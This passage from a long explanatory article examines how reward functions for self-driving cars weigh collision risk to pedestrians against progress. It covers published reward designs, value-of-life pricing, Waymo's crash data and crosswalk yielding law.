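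The study provides only limited evidence about pedestrians. In one example, a car trained by imitation hit a person getting out of a double-parked car, while the combined policy left enough room. But Lu and colleagues give no separate failure rate for pedestrians, and the recorded people couldn't react to the car. The collision term, as written, measures distance only to other vehicles. Even if it also covered people, a car passing 1 m from someone at the kerb would get no penalty at any speed. The reward also gives little weight to later collisions, because the discount factor is 0.92. If each step lasts a fifteenth of a second, as in the recordings, a collision 3 s ahead counts for about 2% of its full penalty. The car would therefore have to learn from the human examples to slow down early for someone who might step out.

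### Progress first, then safety

Developers still combine imitation with rewards, though the rewards have become more elaborate. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) describes a training schedule for driving systems built on vision-language models, which are trained on both images and text. After the imitation phase, the system generates a group of paths for each scene, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the paths that score above the group's average.

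In the "Run" stage, the score is the original PDM score. Ye and colleagues found that the system improved its progress first, because that was the easiest part of the score to raise, and caused more collisions as a result. In the "Walk" stage, the score becomes

gate × (NC + DAC + end-point reward).

NC, the term for at-fault collisions, and DAC, the term for staying on the drivable area, are the same as in the PDM score. The gate is 0 if either term is 0, and 1 otherwise. The end-point reward is 1 when the path ends less than 20 units from the expert's end point. It drops to 0.8 at 20 units and by another 0.2 for every further 10 units, down to 0.

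The table shows different orders of training for one system, with the recorded human drivers for comparison. All figures are out of 100.

| Training after imitation | No at-fault collision | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 94.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Walk only | 99.1 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Both together | 98.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Walk, then Run | 98.9 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Run, then Walk | 98.6 | 88.9 | 91.8 |
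| Human drivers | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Starting with the Run stage gives the highest overall score, in half the training time of the reverse order, which the system's developers originally used. Training with Walk alone produces a safer car, with a shortfall of 0.9 points on the collision measure compared with 1.4 for Run first. The Run-first car also makes more progress than the human drivers did. Calling this schedule the best means accepting how the PDM score weighs safety against progress. Ye and colleagues also tried adding a time-to-collision term to the Walk stage. It slightly improved both safety measures but reduced progress, which lowered the overall score, so they left it out.

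Rewarding the car for ending near the expert's end point also constrains its behaviour only loosely at a crossing. If the units are metres and the expert drives past the person at the kerb at 10 m/s, a car that yields by braking at 2 m/s² is only 16 m behind after four seconds, so it still gets the full end-point reward. The Walk stage therefore removes the penalty for yielding that the PDM score imposes. But the car would also get the full reward if the expert yielded and the car drove past without hitting anyone. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that ending near the expert's end point guarantees neither a safe path nor good progress.

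### Asking people to rate possible paths

A recording shows only what one driver did, but other choices may have been as reasonable or better. Raters can compare the alternatives. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo collected such ratings for its end-to-end driving benchmark. The benchmark contains 4,021 segments of unusual driving, each 20 seconds long, and encounters with pedestrians are among the three largest categories.

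The ratings work as follows:

1. Waymo selects a critical moment in a segment.
2. Expert raters see three possible paths for the next five seconds and give each a score from 0 to 10. At least one of the three must score above 6.
3. A driving system plans its own path from the same moment, and scores higher the more closely that path matches one the raters liked.

At the crossing, raters might score easing off at 9, stopping at 6 and holding speed at 3. A system that eases off would then score well even if the recorded driver stopped, whereas a measure of distance from the recorded path would penalize it.

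Xu and colleagues argue that ratings also cover cases that formulas handle badly. Calculating the PDM score requires the position and future path of everything the car might hit, which are hard to label for something like a flock of birds. The score also heavily penalizes leaving the road, even to avoid an emergency. Ratings also have an advantage over recordings, because a rater can give a dangerous path a low score without anyone having to drive it.

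Raters can only choose among the three paths they are shown. If all three reach the crossing at nearly the same speed, raters cannot indicate that the car should have slowed down earlier. The ratings are also few. Waymo has released them for the 479 validation segments, but the 2,037 training segments have none, so the ratings are better suited to evaluating a system than to training one.

### What developers publish

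*DriveFoundry* (2026), by the carmaker Xiaomi EV, describes how a company can use human judgement in training. The driving model proposes several paths, and a separate set of rules removes any that break a hard constraint. The model then picks the path with the highest estimated value, based partly on written rewards and partly on what it has learned from assessments of earlier paths. When the driving model fails, another model helps annotate the scene and the alternatives, and experts correct the annotations. The company then retrains the driving model on the corrected cases and a sample of older ones.

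Xiaomi's approach combines a priority ordering, a reward and learning from people. In simulation, its larger model had fewer close encounters than a competing model nearly four times its size, but made less progress and had a lower overall score. Tests on real vehicles showed that the system can run on a car, but not how it treats pedestrians. The general formulas don't specify how much delay the car should accept to reduce the risk to pedestrians.

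Waymo's papers are more specific about some details, but they don't include the objective its cars use on the road. Lu and colleagues give their full reward for a research experiment in simulation, but the planner that picked out the difficult segments is internal to the company. Xu and colleagues withhold the city names for confidentiality, so outsiders can't easily check whether the paths that raters liked complied with local yielding rules.

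### Objections to learning from people

Human drivers speed, and many don't stop for people waiting to cross. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the people it observes act optimally, so it treats a bad habit as a preference. If most drivers in the recordings fail to yield, the learned reward will give little weight to yielding.

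Developers who learn only from careful drivers are still choosing the weights indirectly, because drivers differ in what they prioritise. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recovered separate rewards for individual motorway drivers and found at least one who put speed ahead of comfort. Dropping the assumption that people act optimally, as *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* does, helps with occasional lapses, but a habit that most drivers share will still look like a preference. A safety gate that checks only for collisions doesn't solve the problem either, because a car can fail to yield without hitting anyone.

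Different rewards can also explain the same behaviour. At the first invented crossing, 80% of drivers yielded when doing so meant a delay of 8 s. That fits *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.39 just as well as *a* = 1 and *b* = 9.39. If yielding took 20 s, 80% would still yield under the first reward, but almost nobody would under the second. Recordings from crossings with different delays can separate the two, as the second crossing did. When several rewards still fit the data, developers can work with all of them. *A survey of decision-making and planning methods for self-driving vehicles* describes a method that samples many rewards consistent with the recordings and calculates a limit on how badly a policy could do. However, the limit can't account for a feature the designers left out of every reward.

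Collisions are a harder case because they hardly ever appear in the recordings. If no recorded driver hits anyone, raising the collision penalty always makes the recorded paths slightly more probable, so no finite penalty fits best. The designers have to cap the penalty themselves, and the cap they choose helps determine how much risk the car accepts. Recordings of safe driving can show that drivers avoid collisions, but not how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid one.

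Near misses provide more information about how people avoid a crash, and researchers may not need many. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) trained a simulated vehicle and pedestrian on between 50 and 336 dangerous encounters. The vehicle's average reward rose from −6.83 with 50 encounters to −2.14 with 200, then hardly changed as more were added. But this plateau doesn't prove that 200 encounters cover the unusual behaviour of children or of people who have been drinking.

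Ratings also favour the car's viewpoint. The recordings in WOD-E2E come from eight cameras on the vehicle. When a car passes 1 m from someone on the kerb at 10 m/s, the path may look fine to raters because the lane is empty, while the pedestrian finds it frightening.

Researchers can also learn the pedestrian's objective. Noonan and colleagues estimated what mattered to both parties, and Nasernejad recovered a reward for the pedestrian. Designers could replace Crosato and colleagues' handwritten pedestrian term with a recovered reward like this. But a reward based on near misses would mostly describe how people avoid being hit, and would capture little of how they would like a car to approach them. A virtual-reality trial like Orfanou and colleagues' could measure those preferences more directly if participants rated each approach from the kerb.

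## How much collision risk a reward function accepts

Each of the four views leads to an objective that accepts some chance of hitting a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues devised a way to calculate the accepted chance from the reward function alone, without training a car. They applied it to published driving rewards in the 2023 journal version of their study.

### The indifference point

The method compares three drives. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it crashes halfway, and in the third it never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would put the successful drive first and the crash last. If a reward function ranks the drives in that order, there is some probability of a crash at which it rates setting off and staying parked as equally good. This is its *indifference point*. Writing *S*, *P* and *K* for the returns of the successful, parked and crashed drives, and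 *c* for the probability of a crash,

(1 − *c*)*S* + *cK* = *P*, so *c* = (*S* − *P*)/(*S* − *K*).

Suppose a reward function gives +100 for completing a 5 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −1,000 for a trip that ends in a crash. Driving and parking then have the same expected reward when the probability of a crash per trip, *c*, is 100/1,100, or one in 11. Parking is the better choice only if the car crashes more than once for every 10 trips it completes. If the crashed trip covers half the distance, the break-even rate is one crash per 10.5 × 5 km, or 52.5 km of driving.

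The same sum run backwards gives the penalty needed for a chosen standard:

| Crash penalty | Completed trips per crash | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 52 km |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 km |
| 20,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 km |

Most collision penalties in the published rewards described so far are 100 or less, but the progress rewards paired with them are often small too.

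Some reward functions give points for distance instead of arrival. At 1 point per metre and a penalty of 1,000 points per crash, the car breaks even at one crash per kilometre. Such a reward can also rank the three drives in the wrong order. On a 5 km trip, a car that crashes halfway earns 2,500 points and loses 1,000, so it finishes 1,500 points ahead of a parked car. On a 1 km trip it would finish 500 points behind, so a designer who tests only short routes would miss the fault.

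The indifference point marks the worst driving that still earns a higher return than not driving at all. A car with the 52 km reward may crash far less often than once every 52 km, because avoiding a crash always raises its return. The same calculation works with any other safe default in place of the parked car. At a crossing, the natural default is to stop and wait, and the calculation then gives the yield-or-go threshold.

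### Nineteen published rewards

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They picked 10 to examine closely and wrote to the researchers for details the papers left out. They then applied eight checks to the reward functions. Failing any of the first five means the reward function has a fault, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

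| Check | The problem it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Extra reward for behaviour, with no assurance that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| 2. Preference order | A worse drive scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 testable rewards |
| 3. Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
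| 4. Learnable loopholes | The car can collect reward through bad driving, such as circling | One mild case |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something that matters has no term | All 10 |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the trained car looks right | All 8 whose designers described their method |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits settings such as the discount factor or step length | 9 of 10 |

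Shaping can work against pedestrians. One surveyed reward penalises every lane change, although drivers also change lanes to give more room to somebody walking unpredictably at the roadside. Penalising a manoeuvre in this way differs from trading one real outcome for another. A car that uses a little more fuel to avoid a collision has gained overall, provided that the weights are right. Of the 10 papers examined closely, 8 used shaping, and none of the 8 guaranteed that it was harmless.

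In their preference check, Knox and colleagues compared the reward for leaving the car parked with the reward for a drive that crashes halfway through. They could not calculate this for one of the 10 reward functions. Of the other 9, 7 gave the drive that crashes a higher reward.

Some reward functions penalize collisions lightly compared with what they give for driving. One reward for urban driving in the CARLA simulator is highest at 5 m/s, where a car going straight gains 4.9 points every tenth of a second after a small time penalty. A collision subtracts 10 points, which the car regains in about a fifth of a second of driving. A car that drives this way for 10 seconds and then hits something finishes with 480 points, while one that stays parked for those 10 seconds has −10. The reward published with CARLA gives 1 point per metre and, as Knox and colleagues list it, subtracts 0.00002 points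 for a collision that does the maximum damage. In both cases, the main deterrent is that a crash ends the drive.

The remaining two rewards each had a very lax indifference point. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision. They took the crash rate of 16- and 17-year-olds, the worst age group, and multiplied it by 37 to represent the same drivers when legally drunk. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that, and even the strictest accepted a crash rate about 2,000 times as high. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be held to the standards of real roads.

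The strictest reward is also the most relevant here, because it was written for driving through crowds. It deducts 0.1 points per tenth of a second, another 0.1 whenever the car changes speed, and 1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5) for hitting a pedestrian or a fixed obstacle at *v* m/s. An impact at 6 m/s therefore loses 36,500 points. Suppose a successful drive takes one minute, and the alternative is to stand still until the simulation stops at two minutes. Driving then loses about 60 fewer points than standing still, so the reward favours driving if fewer than about one drive in 600 ends in a 6 m/s impact, or fewer than one in 25 if the impacts happen at 1 m/s. The accepted risk also depends on how long the stationary car keeps losing points. If it lost them for an hour, the reward would favour driving even with a 9% chance of an impact at 6 m/s.

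Newer reward functions are not obviously better. In the one by Chang and colleagues, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at 10 m/s is six to ten times the reward for reaching a goal. If a parked car scores zero and the smaller terms are ignored, a car that hits a pedestrian on one trip in 7 to one trip in 11 scores the same on average as a car that stays parked. Chang and colleagues did not propose the reward as a standard for real streets, but a designer who reused it would also adopt that ratio of penalty to reward.

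The survey covers research prototypes and examines only 10 papers closely. The human benchmark counts collisions of every kind, while some of the simulated tasks were short and deliberately hard. These limitations don't come close to explaining a 2,000-fold difference.

### Why a realistic penalty stalls learning

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. A car that has just begun to learn crashes constantly, and if each crash subtracts 20 million points, its best option is to stay still, so it gathers no experience and never improves. Even a car that has improved to one crash per 100,000 completed trips would do better to park, because at +100 per trip it still averages about −100 points a trip. Driving scores better than parking only once the car completes more than 200,000 trips per crash, and by then it has little left to learn.

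The size of the crash penalty also makes it hard to estimate returns precisely enough. Most learning methods train a network to predict returns. If its prediction is wrong by one part in 100,000 of the penalty, the error is 200 points, twice what the whole trip is worth. An error that large would hide the difference between a smooth approach to a crossing and a clumsy one.

Knox and colleagues agree that the first difficulty is real but reject the usual response to it. They argue that the tolerable level of risk is part of the task and should not depend on how well the car currently drives. They propose fixing the real penalty at the level people would want, then training with a smaller one that rises to the real value as the car improves. In the example, a car that completes *n* trips per crash earns more reward by driving than by parking only while the penalty is below 100*n*. Training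 could therefore use a penalty just under 1,000 when the car manages 10 trips per crash, and just under 100,000 when it manages 1,000. Because the penalty reaches its real value before training ends, the best policy at the end is the best one under the real reward. Training can also start from a policy that already drives tolerably, such as one trained by imitation.

The proposal is sensible, but Knox and colleagues did not test it, and they leave learning under a properly strict reward to later research. The last stages would require a great deal of simulated driving because crashes would be so rare. At one crash per million kilometres, even Gigaflow's 1.6 billion simulated kilometres would contain only about 1,600 crashes to learn from, and presumably few of those would involve pedestrians. Chae and colleagues had too few crashes to learn from even at a much lower standard of safety.

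Designers can also leave the strict standard out of the reward and enforce it with a separate layer of rules that vetoes dangerous actions, as in Xiaomi's system. The learned part can then have a lax reward without making the whole car lax. But anyone who relies on this has to show that the veto catches the dangerous actions the reward would allow.

### Pricing harm in money

Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding weights by converting every outcome into money. The reward is then the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone affected, including people outside the car. Governments already make this conversion, so it is less arbitrary than it sounds. The *value of a statistical life* expresses what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected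 death, which is the figure the US Department of Transportation used in 2020.

Putting a price on life makes a car cautious at a crossing, although many people expect it to make the car callous. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a pedestrian's death weighs as much as 2.1 billion seconds of delay. When yielding takes 8 s, the car should therefore yield whenever driving on adds more than about a one-in-260-million chance of killing the person. If one collision in 20 were fatal and the others carried no penalty, the limit would be one collision in 13 million such decisions. At the same $20 an hour, a reward function that treats a collision as equal to 1,000 seconds of delay prices the collision at about $5.60.

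Over a whole trip, however, the same price is lenient. If a 5 km trip is worth $10 more than it costs to provide, driving beats parking as long as the car kills fewer than one person per 1.16 million trips, or 5.8 million km. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put human drivers at about one fatal accident per million hours, which at 30 km/h is one per 30 million km. Driving would therefore still score higher than parking for a car about five times as deadly as a human driver. A designer who prices collisions in money still needs a separate limit on overall risk, because people value trips highly enough to justify a death rate that nobody would permit.

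Other objections concern where the prices come from. The value of a statistical life rests on what people would pay to reduce risks to themselves, but here the pedestrian runs the risk while the passenger gets the benefit. What people can pay also depends on their income, so a company that estimated the value street by street would have its cars take more risks in poor districts. A single national figure avoids that. Fright has no established price. The penalties for breaking the law are hard to add up because, as Knox and colleagues point out, they may be fines, hours lost in court or time in prison.

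The strongest argument for expressing the collision weight in money is that outsiders can then debate it. Few people could say whether a weight of 50 is too low, but most would have an opinion on $5.60.

### Who bears the risk

Adding up harm over everyone affected ignores how the harm is shared. In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) include this distribution in the planner's objective. Their planner estimates the risk each possible path imposes on each road user, meaning the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. It then weighs five principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, take account of who is responsible for the danger, and stay below a maximum acceptable risk. They tested the planner on 2,000 simulated traffic scenes.

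An invented example shows how the first three can conflict. A car is about to pass a pedestrian walking along the edge of the road while a van approaches in the other lane. The risks are in arbitrary units.

| Path | Pedestrian's risk | Passenger's risk | Total | Higher of the two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the lane | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Move towards the van | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
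| Move over and speed up | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Keeping to the lane creates the least total risk, but the pedestrian bears all of it. Moving over minimizes the risk to whoever is worst off. A designer using only equality would choose the third path, which is riskier for the passenger than either alternative and no safer for the pedestrian than keeping to the lane. That is a good reason to combine equality with the other principles, but doing so requires weights, so the designer again has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

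Passengers chose the trip and sit inside a protective shell, which argues for giving the pedestrian's risk more weight than the passenger's, despite the objections that passengers never agreed to take on risk for strangers and that people might refuse to ride in a car that adds to theirs. How much responsibility should count is a harder question. Taking it into account, as RSS does, reduces the protection of someone who steps out against a red light, and whether that person is reckless, confused or six years old can't be determined from a car's cameras.

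In ordinary traffic, the car usually has a fourth option, which is to slow down and pass after the van has gone. That might cut the pedestrian's risk to 1 and leave the passenger's near zero, while adding a few seconds to the trip. Dividing the risk between them is a hard problem mainly when the planner rules out that delay. For routine encounters, then, how the reward function weighs risk against delay matters more than how it divides risk between the people involved.

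### How often deployed cars hit people

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. The company estimates that average human drivers would have been in 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, which makes the reduction 93%. Allowing for chance in a count as small as 7, and treating the estimate of 93 as exact, the reduction would be between roughly 85% and 97%.

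If a 5 km trip earns +100, as in the earlier example, the reward function would need a penalty of about 94 million for injuring a pedestrian to hold the car to the human standard in this comparison. Holding it to Waymo's record of one such crash per 62 million km would require a penalty of about 1.2 billion.

The 7 crashes include any reported injury, whoever was at fault. The 93 is an estimate that Waymo bases on police records for the counties where it operates, excluding motorways. Waymo raises the injury figures because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still be less safe than a careful driver.

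The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, provides an independent check. In their July preprint, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers.

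The study doesn't establish whether Waymo's cars have fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers. It found one Waymo crash, compared with about four expected at the human rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.69, so the data are consistent with anything from 97% fewer pedestrian crashes to 69% more. The method also excludes most contacts with pedestrians, because Teoh and colleagues judged 33 of the 39 pedestrian crashes across all companies too minor to report. Excluding these makes the comparison with human drivers fair, since they don't report such crashes either, but a reward function should still penalize bumping someone at walking pace.

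The two sources also give different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's estimate is 0.34 pedestrian-injury crashes per million miles, while the rate in Teoh and colleagues is 0.08 pedestrian crashes of any severity. Part of the gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest is probably geography, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts its cars serve, while Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, which for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's adjustment seems more reasonable for pedestrians, who are concentrated in those same districts. It is fairly secure that Waymo's cars have fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers, but the size of the difference is uncertain. At the lower rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes over 271.3 million miles instead of 93, which would shrink Waymo's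 advantage to about 70%.

Teoh and colleagues found no sign that braking readily for people leads to more rear-end collisions, which would move some of the risk from pedestrians to passengers. Waymo's cars were struck from behind 40% less often than human-driven ones, although the confidence interval just includes no difference.

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for this comparison, because American rules require operators to report crashes but not the distance they drive. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can know how common crashes are for the other companies. The available mileage also isn't broken down by speed limit or light conditions. For pedestrians, the most useful denominator would be the number of people a car meets at crossings and kerbs, because a fleet that drove mostly at night on empty streets would look safe per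 mile however it treated the few people it met. Neither study includes that number.

Crash counts leave out close calls. In June 2026, CNN (2026) reported hundreds of incidents, drawn from police reports, calls for service and council meetings, in which Waymo cars had behaved in confused and potentially dangerous ways. According to Maxwell's (2026) summary of the investigation, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, the incidents included alleged failures to yield to pedestrians, and San Francisco residents described near misses with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

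Both accounts can be true. The complaints show that close calls happen even when the injury rate is low, but not that Waymo's cars have more of them than human drivers do, because complaints reach public records haphazardly and nobody has collected the same kind of complaint about human drivers. According to CNN, federal and state rules do not require Waymo to keep a full record of near misses. Maxwell writes that a proposal in Arizona to require companies to report them failed.

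### Why a crash rate does not reveal the reward

Crash rates depend on much besides the reward function, so Waymo's record doesn't show that it places an enormous penalty on hitting people.

A car's crash rate depends on its perception and prediction at least as much as on the risk its reward function accepts. Two cars whose tolerances differ by a factor of 100 could each meet a million people at the kerb and have the same expected number of collisions, 0.1. One accepts a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 at each encounter, but predicts so well that only 100 encounters carry that much risk and the rest carry almost none. The other accepts only 1 in 100,000, but predicts so poorly that it drives on at that limit 10,000 times. The difference in tolerance would show only when the car that predicts better met a situation it could not interpret, such as fog or a costume parade.

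Crash counts also depend on how other people drive. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and judged that the company could probably not have prevented most of them. We can't infer a policy's objective from a crash that no policy could have avoided. Crash counts also don't separate the effect of the planner's objective from that of safeguards such as speed caps, vetoes and the company's choice of streets. In May 2026, for instance, Waymo suspended its motorway service in four areas while it reconsidered how its cars handle roadworks, which lowered the risk there without changing any reward.

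A car's crash record gives at most a lower bound on the collision risk its reward function accepts. If the reward function decided whether to set off, and the car's estimate of its own risk were accurate, a car that drives must accept a risk at least as high as its actual crash rate, and could accept a much higher one. In practice a taxi company decides whether its cars set off, so even this bound is doubtful. A single collision is weaker evidence still, including the one with a child near a school in Santa Monica that the NTSB, the American accident investigator, is still examining.

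The car's choices when nothing goes wrong would reveal the exchange rate. These include how long it waits, how much room it leaves and how far it slows down for people who then stay on the kerb. Researchers could apply inverse reinforcement learning to records of these choices, as they do with human drivers, to estimate how many seconds of delay the car accepts to avoid a given risk. Every crossing would then supply evidence, instead of only the one in several million where something goes wrong. The operators hold these records, and no crash-reporting rule requires them to hand over those of uneventful crossings.

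## Whether the car must always yield: law, custom and traffic flow

A car can have an excellent crash record and still make people wait at every crossing, because crash counts omit the time pedestrians lose and any fright they feel when it drives past them. The law gives pedestrians priority at many crossings, but drivers often don't yield, so developers have to decide whether their cars should follow the law or do what drivers do.

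### What the law requires

California's main rule is section 21950 of its Vehicle Code, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21950*. Drivers must yield to a pedestrian crossing the road in a marked crosswalk, or in an unmarked one at an intersection. When they approach someone in a crosswalk, they must also take due care and slow down as much as that person's safety requires. Pedestrians may not suddenly leave the kerb when a vehicle is close enough to be an immediate hazard, or needlessly hold up traffic while in a crosswalk. Drivers still owe a duty of care to pedestrians who break these rules.

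According to the law firm Shouse Law Group, a normal street corner in California usually counts as an unmarked crosswalk unless signs prohibit crossing. A car that yielded only where its cameras detected painted lines would therefore often break the law.

Read literally, California's duty to yield begins when the person is in the roadway, so it does not yet apply to the person in the running example, who is still at the kerb. At a zebra crossing, section 26 of the German road traffic regulations requires drivers to approach at moderate speed, let anyone cross who recognisably wants to, and wait if necessary. This duty can therefore begin while the person is still on the pavement. But at a corner with no zebra crossing or traffic lights, pedestrians in Germany generally have no priority over traffic going straight on.

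In California, a rule based on where the pedestrian is standing covers most of the car's duty to yield, but in Germany the car also has to judge whether someone at a zebra crossing wants to cross.

### How often human drivers yield

Human drivers comply with these laws unevenly. Fitzpatrick, Turner and colleagues (2006), in *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Unsignalized Crossings*, measured yielding at American crossings with different kinds of signs and signals. On streets with a 35 mph (56 km/h) speed limit, about 17% of drivers yielded at crossings that had only high-visibility signs and markings. On slower streets with a sign in the roadway, the rate was about 87%. At crossings with red signals or beacons, it was above 90%.

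These rates largely determine how long a pedestrian waits. Suppose cars pass in a single lane every 6 s, too close together for anyone to cross between them, and each driver yields with probability *h*. On average, (1 − *h*)/*h* cars go by before one stops. If 17% of drivers yield, about five cars pass first, and the pedestrian waits an average of about 30 s after the first car arrives. If 87% yield, the average wait is about 1 s.

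In this example, one car eventually stops for the pedestrian whatever the yielding rate. At a higher rate, an earlier car stops, so the pedestrian waits less and the total number of stops stays the same. In lighter traffic, a higher rate can add a stop, because the pedestrian could have crossed in a natural gap without stopping anyone.

### Why a car that always yields might get stuck

A steady stream of pedestrians can hold up a car even if nobody tries to take advantage of it. Suppose people arrive independently at an average rate of λ per second, and each keeps the car waiting for *T* seconds after stepping out. The car's average wait is then

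(e^(λ*T*) − 1 − λ*T*)/λ.

A person walking at 1.4 m/s takes 5 s to cross a road 7 m wide. If everyone crosses from the car's side, each person is just over a metre past the car's path after 3 s. The table compares a car that waits until the whole road is empty with one that waits only until its own path is clear by that margin.

| Average time between pedestrians | Wait for an empty road | Wait for a clear path |
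|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
| 5 s | 3.6 s | 1.1 s |
| 2 s | 17 s | 4 s |
| 1 s | 142 s | 16 s |

Always yielding causes little delay at most crossings but a great deal at a few very busy ones. The delay also depends heavily on how soon the car sets off again, although the figures exclude the time it needs to pull away. Real pedestrians often walk in groups, which leaves longer gaps and shortens the wait.

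Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, argues that pedestrians will change their behaviour in response to automated cars. He treats a crosswalk as a game of Chicken. With human drivers, a pedestrian who steps out risks meeting one who is distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. An automated car avoids risk, so the pedestrian can expect it to stop and cross "with impunity". Once people learn this, automated cars become slow in busy districts, and some travellers may prefer a vehicle that pedestrians still fear. Soni and Fox used the same kind of game to argue that a car should sometimes refuse to yield.

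Millard-Ball also sees a benefit, because cities could become much easier to walk in. People who step out at a crosswalk because they trust cars to stop are often only using a priority the law already gives them. The argument is stronger when people cross against a signal or away from a crosswalk.

Pedestrians would need great confidence in the car to behave this way. If being hit is as bad as losing a million seconds, stepping out blindly to save 10 seconds makes sense only if the chance of being hit is below one in 100,000. In practice, people can check whether the car is slowing before they step out, so they don't need that much confidence in advance.

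Observations of how people behave around self-driving cars are mixed. On five Waymo rides in June 2023, a reporter for Tech Brew (2023) saw pedestrians and drivers keep well away from the car, apparently because they were unsure what it would do. The traffic recordings that Pu and colleagues analysed also suggest that people were more cautious around a self-driving car. By contrast, an anonymous commenter on the technology site Slashdot described a Waymo stuck at a stop sign for at least five minutes while a crowd walked to a car park, though the crowd might have held up a law-abiding human driver for just as long. None of this shows whether pedestrians become bolder as they learn that a car will stop.

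### How Waymo's cars have behaved at crossings

In December 2024, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that Waymo's cars often didn't stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. In his account, quoted in Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, he took one step off the kerb and waited. In more than 20 attempts, the cars stopped about three times in ten. He tried crossing with a second person and in lighter traffic, among other variations, but couldn't work out what made a car stop, except that the cars did stop when he darted into the street. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, adds that Fowler recorded more than a dozen failures to yield within a week.

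Waymo told Fowler that its cars look for "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion, and also take into account the speed and closeness of other vehicles. It said a car might not stop if the vehicles beside it weren't yielding. Waymo did not admit to breaking any law but acknowledged that its cars could interact better with pedestrians. Fowler replied that the company's ability to predict his behaviour doesn't override a law meant to protect him.

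The statute partly supports each side. Someone who steps off the kerb and stands still is arguably not yet "crossing". But the separate duty of care covers any pedestrian within a crosswalk, moving or not, so driving past at full speed is hard to defend even on Waymo's reading. Phil Koopman, who researches automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed with Fowler that the cars should stop.

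Fowler's test doesn't establish how often Waymo's cars yield in general. If they stopped six times in 20, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%, and every attempt was at the same crosswalk. According to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*, the road had a 35 mph limit and many human drivers also drove through. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that drivers yielded about 17% of the time at crossings with the same limit, so a 30% rate may be better than human drivers manage on such roads, but nobody counted how many human drivers stopped for Fowler.

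In June 2025, the local news site SFist summarised a San Francisco Chronicle report that Waymo's cars had become more assertive and had begun rolling forward when a pedestrian had almost cleared the road. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting such changes, took a Chronicle reporter on a ride to observe them. SFist calls the rolling start technically against the rules. Section 21950, however, requires the driver to yield and take due care, but doesn't explicitly require waiting until the whole road is clear. Whether a rolling start complies depends on how close the pedestrian still is and how fast the car sets off.

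By December 2025, Waymo was describing the change as deliberate. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, as saying the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said Waymo needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it. Bindley also reports that the cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Ludwick explained that traffic rules can conflict, since drivers must not cross that line but must also not obstruct traffic.

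### Writing the duty as an objective

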